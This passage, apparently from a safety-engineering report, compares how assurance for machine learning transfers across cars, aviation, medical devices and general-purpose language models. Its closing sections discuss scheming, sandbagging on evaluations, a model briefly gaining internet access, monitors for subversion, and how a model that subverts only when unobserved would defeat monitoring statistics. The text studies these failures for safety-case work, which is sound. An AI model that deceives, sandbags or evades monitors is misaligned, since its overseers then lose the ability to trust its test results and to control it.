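| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

An engineer can read the expected effort from the column. Such tables are based on the idea that sufficiently rigorous development leaves an acceptably small risk of software failure. Engineers can therefore follow the prescribed methods instead of measuring the error rate of the finished software.

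This link between assurance level and methods is weaker for a neural network. A team can follow every prescribed step and still produce a detector that misses 5% of signs, so the team has to measure the error rate and show that the rest of the system can tolerate those errors. Many of the prescribed methods also make no sense for a network.

Salay and colleagues checked the 34 methods that the standard lists for individual software units. Some work unchanged, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, or injecting faults (for a network, by breaking connections or changing weights at random). Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers read the code together, because nobody can read a network's weights in this way. About 40% do not apply, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. The highly recommended methods that still work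 are mostly those for the lower safety levels, so the standard's tables of methods are least useful at the levels with the strictest requirements.

In a longer assessment, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) distinguished two causes of the problem. A network may lack a complete specification, and engineers may be unable to interpret its internal workings. They calculated the share of methods that remain usable, counting each highly recommended method twice and each recommended one once, and averaged it over the four levels. Verification here means checking a design or program against its specification, for instance by inspection, and excludes testing.

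| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| Complete specification, but engineers cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

A camera network usually has both problems, a case the table leaves out. The published figures still set bounds for this case if a method that remains usable under each problem separately also remains usable under both. At most 26% of the verification methods remain, and possibly none. For testing, one problem removes 48% of the methods and the other removes 3%, so between 49% and 52% remain. Most of the usable methods are therefore tests. However, the percentages measure how many recommendations remain, and a lost method may matter much more or less than its weight suggests.

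Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state the purpose of a method and leave the details open. For example, it could replace the rule about variable names with a requirement to use accepted techniques for making a component easier to understand. A purpose transfers to another sector more easily than a coding rule, but the reviewer then has to judge whether the chosen technique achieves it. Salay and colleagues also advise against using one network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, because retraining could rearrange its internal structure arbitrarily and leave no stable components to assess.

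### Borrowing from aerospace

*Safely Entering the Deep* describes six workshops in which researchers and Swedish vehicle companies discussed these gaps. The participants could not say whether ISO 26262 should treat a network as a software unit or as a larger component. They asked whether a wrong label could count as a hardware failure, which would let them use the standard's numerical targets for hardware. They also asked what complete test coverage would mean for a network, and wondered how far images from a car could help train a network for a truck, whose camera sits higher. The railway firm has the same problem with its locomotive.

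The researchers also surveyed 49 practitioners, of whom 20 worked mainly on road vehicles and 14 in aerospace. Only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared to verify systems that use machine learning. The respondents were volunteers, and many were probably already interested in the subject, so the results are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

The paper advises carmakers to learn from aerospace. Its literature review found 64 relevant papers, including 29 from 2002 to 2007 that were mostly about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers. Automotive work dominated a later group of 25. Carmakers could follow the earlier work by recording the exact training data, network layout and learning algorithm with each software version, and by writing requirements for what the network should learn.

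Such record-keeping should transfer well because it does not depend on the type of input. The case for borrowing verification methods is weaker, because a flight controller typically works with measured quantities such as speed and angle, which engineers can put limits on, whereas a car's camera produces pixels. A large number of papers also does not show that aerospace researchers have solved the problem.

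In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It describes a life cycle for AI components that includes safety requirements, data sets, testing and monitoring in service, all connected by an assurance argument. Developers therefore have a recognised place for evidence about data and training, which the 2017 and 2018 studies had found missing. But the document is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and it does not set an acceptable miss rate for a particular detector. It also covers only road vehicles, so a railway authority need not accept work that follows it.

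### Europe writes the framework first

Aviation grades components by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The letters run in the opposite direction from those in ISO 26262.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) calls the European approach "standards-first". EASA wants to agree on terms and objectives before it approves the first applications, because systems that learn from data need a different kind of assurance than hand-written code. It also has to align aviation rules with the European AI Act. Early guidance shows manufacturers what the regulator is likely to expect before they commit to a design.

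EASA's 2024 guidance covers a broad range of applications, including a camera-based landing aid, corrosion control in aircraft maintenance, and runway debris detection. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, however, EASA will initially accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and none at level A or B. A developer cannot claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. Certification also does not carry over automatically when a network moves to a different processor, so the developer has to analyse which objectives the change affects.

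On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology. EASA hopes the framework will later allow AI in aviation domains beyond those named in the AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the regulations of individual domains.

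That second text matters most for transfer. A general requirement for representative data looks the same for a landing aid and a maintenance tool, but the domain rules have to settle who must show that the data are representative, and to whom. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention a second proposal. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft extending its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations without a human present, with comments due by 12 August.

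Until formal rules exist, EASA handles early applications by agreeing conditions for each project, based on its guidance. In practice, the European route is therefore closer to the American one than its name suggests.

### The United States starts with applications

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from real projects before it writes general rules. It expects developers to use existing certification processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and to start with functions where a failure would do little harm. It reasons that the existing processes have a good safety record, and that experience with networks is too limited to show which new rules would help. It also relies on industry standards, which committees can revise faster than a regulator can change the law.

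Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project, for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose the function partly because it belongs to level D and the pilot makes the decision. The company described the network, its intended operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations and recorded the agreement in an Issue Paper, the document the FAA uses to settle new certification questions.

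The agreement gives later applicants an example of evidence that the FAA has found suitable, but it does not show that another network is safe. It also covers an easy case, because the network replaces an existing algorithm. Engineers can presumably compare the two, as they did with the ACAS Xu networks and the original table, but they have no such reference for a camera network. One of the three writers works for Collins and the other two for helicopter manufacturers, so an independent account of the project would be useful.

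Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied European guidance and an American approach to the same system. It identifies which lamp someone has connected to an aircraft's electronics by measuring voltage at different currents. They tested it against EASA's guidance and against the Overarching Properties, a framework that the FAA supports. This framework requires a developer to argue three things:

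- the intended behaviour is complete and correct
- the system does what the developers intended, in the conditions they can foresee
- any other part of the system has no unacceptable effect.

The system met key EASA objectives, but many others did not apply because they concern interaction between people and AI. Applying the American framework exposed several weaknesses in the argument for the network. The two approaches were useful for different things on this small system, which is a reason to combine them.

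The example also shows that the integrity level depends on how the network is used, not on the network itself. Luettig and colleagues consider the same technique for cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A. If the system detects no lamps in the cabin lighting, the cabin is dark but safe because the emergency lights still work. The same failure in the emergency lighting is hazardous, so the emergency system needs independent backup. Their analysis also lists a possible fire if the system mistakes another device for a lamp, and does not restrict this to emergency lighting. If the cabin lighting system could also cause such a fire, level D would be hard to defend without other protection.

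### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

Aircraft cross borders, so manufacturers want one approval that both American and European regulators accept. They largely have this for conventional software, because both regulators accept the same standard, called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are writing an equivalent for machine learning, called ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. Their committee drew on work from other sectors, including the AMLAS method and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars.

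The draft adds a second V to the usual V-shaped development process, which makes a W. In the first V, developers set requirements for the network, manage the data, train it and verify the result. In the second, they implement the trained network on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again. Existing standards still cover the hardware and ordinary software, so a manufacturer can reuse its procedures for those parts.

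According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, up to level C. It will not cover information security or human factors. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The accompanying use cases are planned for June 2027, about six months after the standard.

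EASA worries that the draft will come too late for its rulemaking, and wants it to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process and does not cover the finished network enough. The agency wants developers to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data, then show that the deployed system meets them.

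This disagreement affects how much a developer could reuse. A company that has shown it manages data and software versions properly can follow the same procedures in its next project, and a reviewer may need to check only the differences. But the company has to measure each new network from scratch. A standard that gives more weight to process would therefore make reuse easier, but it could also let a developer rely on good procedures when the new network performs badly.

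### Civil rules for military aircraft

Military aircraft fall outside EASA's authority, but military authorities often adapt civil standards. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus's defence business, tries out the draft civil process on two hypothetical systems. The first, at level D, uses a camera to locate an aircraft approaching a tanker for refuelling. The second, at level E, recognises vehicles, buildings and weapons in infrared images from a drone.

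They concluded that the objectives could apply to both systems and rejected none of them. The difficulty lies in meeting the objectives.

| Part of the civil process | What happens in military use |
|---|---|
| Assigning a function and a safety level | carries over |
| Defining the operating conditions | carries over, but the customer may keep some conditions secret |
| Collecting representative data | carries over, but real images are scarce, so developers need synthetic ones |
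| Testing robustness | carries over, but has to include decoys and jamming |
| Updating the network | may need a faster procedure than the draft provides |
| Learning during operation | outside the draft's scope |

The evidence is limited because neither system was real and the paper works through only the first V, mainly the requirements and the design. The two levels are also the least demanding. The paper assigns Level E to the system that finds targets because a human operator decides what to do with its output. The paper does not analyze ethics or human factors, so a military authority would need another process to address the harm that a misidentified target could cause.

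The worked example also contains the kind of gap that the process should prevent. The drone must operate in desert regions, but the more detailed requirement lists only snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities. The data requirement then gives each of these five settings 20% of the images, which leaves none for the desert. A reviewer could find this error by comparing the requirements, without knowing anything about neural networks.

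### Substantial equivalence in medicine

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

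Under this route, a conclusion about one product serves as a reference point for another. This saves work when the devices are similar, but equivalence can weaken over a chain of comparisons. Suppose a test counts two detectors as equivalent if the new one's detection rate is at most 2 percentage points lower. If the first finds 95% of cases, the second could find 93%, the third 91% and the sixth 85%. Each new detector would pass when compared with the one before it, but the sixth would fail if compared directly with the first.

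Both task and performance can drift along a chain of predicate devices. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these devices descended from one that used no AI or machine learning. In radiology, the task often changed along the chain. A network that outlines an organ and one that detects disease in it may use the same scans, but they fail in different ways and with different consequences.

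The study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is mildly reassuring, but a recall requires someone to notice the fault, and a missed finding on a scan can go unnoticed for a long time. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that devices drift from their predicates than that this drift causes harm.

Equivalence to a predicate also does not show how well a device will work at a particular hospital. Even a fair comparison applies only to the patients and scanners it included. The pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues tested performed differently at another hospital, and a device's performance could decline there by a different amount than its predicate's.

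### Approving future changes in advance

Retraining a network changes the device, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan with the original device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission.

The agency's guidance of December 2024 divides such a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For a pneumonia detector, the plan might allow retraining with images from two new types of scanner. It would specify how the manufacturer collects and labels the images, which tests the new version must pass, and what happens if it fails. The plan could not cover a change from detecting pneumonia to detecting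 tumours, because the device has to keep its intended use.

This resembles the transfer assurance of Picardi and colleagues, except that the regulator reviews the procedure before the manufacturer knows the result. The approval covers a method and an acceptance threshold, so the manufacturer has to supply new evidence for each update and can't loosen the threshold after a disappointing test.

The plan also needs to limit repeated attempts. Suppose an inadequate network has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the manufacturer retrains ten times and tests each inadequate version on new images, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A plan could prevent this by counting failed attempts and requiring a stricter test after each one. Reusing the same test images would create a different problem, because developers would gradually fit the network to them.

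If a later manufacturer uses a device with such a plan as a predicate to show substantial equivalence, American law requires it to compare its own device with the version the agency originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan. It therefore cannot base the comparison on updates that only the original manufacturer has checked.

### What a standard for all sectors could settle

The European AI Act sets common duties for high-risk AI across sectors, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In aviation, these duties take effect through the sector's own rules, which is the purpose of NPA 2025-07. For other sectors, an amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that European safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

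ISO and IEC are attempting something similar for functional safety. Their 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes. The first can meet existing safety standards. The second cannot meet them completely, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference. For the third, engineers cannot yet identify such methods. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to build on the report with requirements, guidance and examples.

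Such a standard could remove some confusion. A carmaker would read a supplier's "level D" label as the strictest grade, while an aircraft manufacturer would read it as almost the loosest. Common definitions would let both see what the supplier had done. A common list of evidence, covering the data, training process, tests and known limits, would also save the supplier from writing a new set of documents for every customer.

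Sectors would still differ in what they do with this evidence. A car can often brake to a stop when its detector fails, an aircraft has to keep flying, and a doctor may be able to order another scan. EASA bases the effort it requires on how much people rely on an AI tool's output. A tool that might otherwise need formal qualification may not need it if someone independently checks everything it produces. A standard could require the railway firm to state and justify a tolerable miss rate for its yard, but the number would depend on the locomotive's brakes, the people beside the track and how much risk the railway's regulator will accept.

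## General-purpose models used in many applications

The rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices start from a product with a stated purpose, but a large language model has no single purpose. Its developer trains it once on a huge collection of text, adjusts it to follow instructions, and sells access to thousands of organisations. A hospital might use it to summarise patient records, while the railway firm uses the same model to summarise drivers' incident reports. Both would like to rely on the developer's test results instead of paying for their own tests.

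### What the developer cannot know

The makers of a road-sign detector can try to write down its operational design domain (ODD), but the developer of a general-purpose model would have to list every task, language and type of user. The operating profile is even harder to write down. The developer could measure the mix of requests across all its customers, but any one customer's mix may be different, so that customer's failure rate may differ from the overall rate.

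The supplier may also change the model without the customer's agreement. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives this as one reason traditional safety cases fit such systems badly, because the owner cannot freeze the configuration that the assessors approved. The hospital could save a few hundred inputs with the model's answers, then rerun the inputs after every update and compare the answers. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the hospital should first run the old version twice, before the supplier withdraws it, to see how much the answers vary without an update.

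It also has to be clear who must produce which evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* asks the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to explain why they consider their models safe enough, but it does not ask this of companies that build products on those models. A developer's safety case could therefore be excellent without covering a specific application, such as discharge summaries.

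### What conversation logs can establish

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that logs of past conversations are not enough to establish the operating profile. Anyone can define a probability distribution over all possible inputs, but defining one is no evidence that future users' inputs will follow it. What people type depends on their choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface design and the work they are doing. The same log is compatible with many accounts of how these factors interact.

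Suppose the model mishandles 1% of routine requests and 20% of questions about drug doses, and 2% of logged requests concern doses. The log is equally consistent with two explanations. The share of dose questions may be stable, or staff may ask about doses only once they trust the system, in which case the share could rise to 20% next year and the overall failure rate from 1.4% to 4.8%.

Mukundan and colleagues state the general problem mathematically for hidden causes. Let o be everything observed and z something unobserved, such as a user's level of trust. A complete model of both has the form:

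p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Here q(z | o) is the assumed relation between the observations and the hidden cause. Different choices of q leave p(o) unchanged, so the firm could not identify the right one even if it knew p(o) perfectly. More conversations of the same kind don't help, so the firm needs either a different kind of evidence, such as a trial that follows how staff change their habits, or a defensible reason to rule out some of the explanations.

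This objection applies to every forecast, including one about stop signs, since no weather record proves that next winter will be like the last. It has more force here because users respond to the model, whereas the weather does not respond to the detector. It has less force when an organisation restricts the use. If the hospital uses the model only to summarise records from one ward, it has a much better basis for estimating what the inputs will be. Mukundan and colleagues accept that such a bounded workflow may support a probability claim. For more open uses, they recommend testing a range of plausible scenarios and making narrower claims.

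They want regulators to require explicit boundaries for the tasks, users, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence that connects the tests to those boundaries. This evidence would go into a "Validity Case" for each claim on which an important decision rests. It has to establish three things:

- construct validity: the output measures what the organisation believes it measures
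- internal validity: the evidence supports the stated relationship in the setting studied
- external validity: that support extends to the people and workflow where the system will be used.

The supplier would provide evidence of the model's abilities and known limits, and the organisation using the model would have to justify its own application. An assessor would then reach one of four findings. The examples in the table are invented.

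| Finding | What should follow | Example: discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning. | Reformulate or withdraw it. | The hospital promises "high quality" without defining it. |
| The claim makes sense, but the evidence is insufficient. | Collect more, narrow the use, or do not rely on it. | Staff have checked only short records. |
| The evidence supports a limited use. | Permit only that use, with monitoring. | A doctor corrects every summary before filing it. |
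| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an assumption fails. | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions. | After an update, the model omits pending tests. |

Mukundan and colleagues set no universal accuracy threshold and don't want a strong result on one question to offset a serious weakness on another. Their proposal is untested. They say that a completed template provides no assurance and that researchers should study whether assessors reach consistent decisions with it.

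### High scores and disappointing use

Medical advice to the public shows why tests of a model should include the people who use it. Mukundan and colleagues describe a randomised, preregistered experiment by Bean and colleagues, published in 2026, with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify the relevant medical conditions and choose a course of action. Some had help from a language model, while the control group used whatever resources they normally would.

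The models performed strongly when tested alone, but participants who used a model identified relevant conditions less accurately than the control group. The two groups' choices of action did not differ significantly, though this does not rule out a modest benefit or harm. Bean and colleagues found that users gave the models incomplete information, models misunderstood users, and users did not consistently follow relevant recommendations.

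Such failures compound. Suppose 70% of users supply the necessary facts, the model gives the right advice in 95% of those cases, and 75% of the users who receive it follow it. If a good outcome requires all three, only about 50% of users get one. Improving the model's accuracy from 95% to 99% raises this to 52%, while increasing the share of users who supply the facts from 70% to 90% raises it to 64%. A benchmark that supplies all the facts in the question measures only how often the model gives the right advice.

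The large number of participants gives a good estimate for these ten scenarios, but ten scenarios are a small sample of medicine. If the effect of the model's help had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across scenarios, the average over ten randomly chosen scenarios would have a standard error of about 6 points, however many people took part. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that model scores can fail to carry over than evidence of what would happen with a particular illness or a newer chatbot.

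Mukundan and colleagues also cite studies that assessed the advice. In one, Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions from patients to four public chatbots, and physicians judged 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The researchers chose the questions to look for failures, so these percentages do not show how often ordinary users receive unsafe advice.

The closest evidence for the hospital's summaries comes from Williams and colleagues, who examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. They found invented information in 42% and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, although the average potential harm was low. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model may do much better. The distinction between kinds of error is more likely to remain useful than these rates. A summary can be fluent and mostly correct yet turn a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy", and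 this error might barely lower a score for overall quality.

### Predicting success from a capability profile

If every use needs a trial like this, few organisations will be able to afford one. Capability profiles are meant to predict success on new tasks without such a trial. By analogy, knowing that an athlete clears 85% of jumps is of little use unless we also know how high the bars were. If we know that the athlete can reliably clear two metres, we can predict failure at three.

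Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues apply this idea to language models in a framework called ADeLe. For each ability, such as planning or reasoning about other people, experts write a rubric that describes what a task demands at each level. A language model then applies the rubrics to thousands of existing test questions. Researchers can use a system's right and wrong answers to estimate the level at which it starts to fail. Like PredictaBoard's assessors, an ability profile forecasts success on unseen questions, but it is also meant to explain the forecast through abilities that many tasks share.

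*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) built on this method. The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate nearly 20,000 test questions on 18 abilities, each with levels from 0 to 5. The two models' ratings differed too much on attention and on remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped those abilities. They merged the remaining 16 into eight groups, because questions that demanded one ability in a group usually demanded the others.

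Their model first calculates a margin for each group that a question requires:

margin = system's level − level the question demands

It then combines the margins into a chance of success:

z = α − ln(average of e^(−margin))

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The constant α applies the same adjustment to every question. If α = 0 and a question demands level 3 in planning and level 1 in language, a system with a planning level of 2 and a language level of 5 has margins of −1 and 4. The formula gives this system a 42% chance of success, compared with 82% if strengths fully compensated for weaknesses (an average margin of 1.5) and 27% if the weakest ability alone decided the outcome. Excellent language skills therefore help only a little when the system cannot plan well enough.

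To test the method, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 systems with known profiles and tried to estimate those profiles from the systems' answers. The correlation between true and estimated levels ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across the eight groups. Using a single α for all systems, they ranked pairs of systems by suitability for work and got the order right 90% of the time. With a separate α for each system, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, because a system with higher abilities and a lower α can give exactly the same answers as one with lower abilities and a higher α.

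The study used the same formula to generate the simulated answers and to analyse them, so the experiment shows only that the method works if the formula is right. Prunty and colleagues leave testing whether real systems follow the formula to future work.

They also profiled six real systems from Google and OpenAI. All six did best on knowledge, language and social understanding, and worst on planning and on reasoning about objects and actions. The researchers surveyed 410 people in six job domains to find out what work requires. Each person chose five important activities from a list of 18 and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities it needed most. The suitability score is an average of a system's abilities, weighted by these points.

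Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems changed little. Respondents gave much of the weight to planning, memory and language for almost every activity. A company choosing between the six systems would therefore have picked the same one from the systems' overall profiles, without surveying employees.

A larger limitation is that the points measure how important an ability is to a task, not how much of it the task requires. Adding up a till and auditing a bank might both depend mainly on planning and memory, and would then get the same score. The workplace study therefore ranks systems and activities, but doesn't make the kind of prediction described in the high-jump comparison, which is how likely a system is to succeed at a particular job. To make such predictions, Prunty and colleagues want to rate workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the test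 questions.

Merging the abilities is risky when the profile is applied to a new task. The suitability score gives every ability in a group the same level, but two abilities that occur together in test questions may occur separately at work. The profiles also describe models without extra tools. Software that keeps a list of a yard's wagons could make up for a model's poor memory of objects, but a profile of the model alone would not show this.

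Prunty and colleagues tried the method with 35 respondents at one company, where communicating and researching appeared to be the best candidates for AI. They set the cutoff for suitability at the median, so about half the activities would rank as suitable even if every system were bad at all of them. That cutoff is acceptable for deciding what to pilot first, which is how they intend the scores to be used, but not for deciding what to deploy.

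### Testing each use where it happens

In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) treat the differences between users and workplaces, which benchmarks try to remove, as the main thing to measure. Their process begins by asking the people affected what they want or fear from a system. Evaluators then turn each concern into behaviour they can observe, test it with suitable users, analyse and report the results, and continue monitoring after deployment.

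The running example is a school that worries about over-reliance on a chatbot. "Over-reliance" is too vague to test, so the evaluators look for signs that teachers and students have stopped reviewing material or making their own judgements. A benchmark of the chatbot's answers could not detect this, because the answers might all be correct.

An experiment by Bastani and colleagues shows that the concern is realistic. Nearly a thousand secondary-school students practised mathematics, some with access to GPT-4. Students who used a general-purpose chat interface did better than the control group during practice, but worse once the researchers took it away. A version with safeguards designed for tutoring largely avoided this harm. The school would have reached the wrong conclusion from practice scores alone. Because both versions used GPT-4, a profile of the model would not have revealed the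 difference between them.

Local test results can also fail to transfer. A trial in which doctors use a model's diagnoses tests the doctors, model and workflow together. If the doctors corrected many of the model's errors, a good result is no evidence for letting the model work alone. The result also may not apply at a hospital whose doctors have less time to check the diagnoses.

Local testing also requires interviews, varied test users and long-term studies, which Schwartz and colleagues admit may be beyond many individual teams. They call for shared methods and support, and want different sites to use common definitions and metrics. A second school could then reuse the definition of over-reliance and the way of measuring it, but collect its own results. Capability profiles could further reduce the work by narrowing the list of models to test, but the evidence for them is still too weak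 to justify skipping the local test.

### Adapting the safety case

Testing a model's summaries or tutoring locally is also a poor way to find out whether it could help cause a disaster. Developers have started to address that question with safety cases, a method borrowed from engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes a common vocabulary for them. A claim may assert a property, set a limit on behaviour or concern the model's capabilities. The argument for it may be a demonstration, a comparison, a causal explanation, a risk estimate or an appeal to a norm. The evidence can include tests, formal proofs, operating data and expert judgement.

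The proposal includes reusable patterns for four recurring problems: abilities that developers discover only after training, tasks without a known correct answer, repeated updates, and decisions about acceptable risk. For tasks without a known correct answer, developers often argue that the system is no worse than the existing one. This may be the only practical argument for a system that evaluates government tenders, one of the proposal's examples. But the error rate of the human process it replaces may never have been measured, in which case the argument leaves the system's error rate unknown. The argument also assumes that the system's errors are about as serious as those of the human process.

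The published case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro uses a claim about ability. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

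The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second has the advantage that only one of the two abilities needs to be missing. If DeepMind were 90% confident that each was missing, and the doubts were unrelated, it could be 99% confident that at least one was. But if one flaw could invalidate both sets of tests, its confidence might be no higher than 90%. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, would be such a flaw, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no proof that the model had not done this.

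The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the abilities on the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in use. They also could not tell exactly what system the case covered, because the case did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant one research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A safety engineer would normally settle these questions before looking at any test result.

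The first premise partly assumes that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. The reviewers offer two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion from a single incident. The CrowdStrike losses exceed it, at an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. DeepMind could reply that the CrowdStrike crash was an accident and that oversight is better at stopping sabotage, but it would need evidence for that, because a harmful change can look like an honest mistake.

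The reviewers add that other safety-critical industries never rely on product tests alone. They expected evidence about DeepMind's development process and organisation as well. They also could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They acknowledge that the case's gaps reflect the state of the field, and they praise DeepMind for publishing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise calls for rethinking the foundations of frontier safety cases in light of the history of safety cases in safety-critical industries.

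### Safety cases before further training

OpenAI now considers safety cases when deciding whether to continue training, partly because of failures described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused access. It built new tests and a monitor, then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the company had used insights from the same failures to design the safeguards, so the replay probably overstates how well they would catch new failures.

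In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it studied the model's behaviour in smaller runs. This approach also transfers evidence from smaller runs to a larger one, and it fails if new behaviour appears only at the larger scale.

In September OpenAI set out how to make a safety case for training new models. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the plan would be enough, but thought full implementation would be a great improvement. By then OpenAI had halted training of its most capable models because one had briefly gained internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Later that month, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities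 in OpenAI's internal system. These vulnerabilities weaken any argument that depends mainly on containment.

The safety argument for a model has to change as the model moves towards public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training, the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's behaviour. Once customers have access, it depends more on that behaviour and on controls in the product. Evidence that a model could not escape an isolated computer therefore does little to support releasing it.

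In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, as quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

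The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose monitors detect no subversion attempts in a million independent sessions. If they catch every attempt, the zero-failure bound puts the true rate at no more than about 3 per million sessions, with 95% confidence. If they catch one in ten, the limit rises to about 30 per million. Even that limit would be invalid if the model attempted subversion only when it expected to escape notice, because the attempts that monitors catch would no longer be a representative sample of all attempts.

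Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The first assessments cover training and internal use, so the hospital will not learn from them how often the model leaves a pending test out of a discharge summary.
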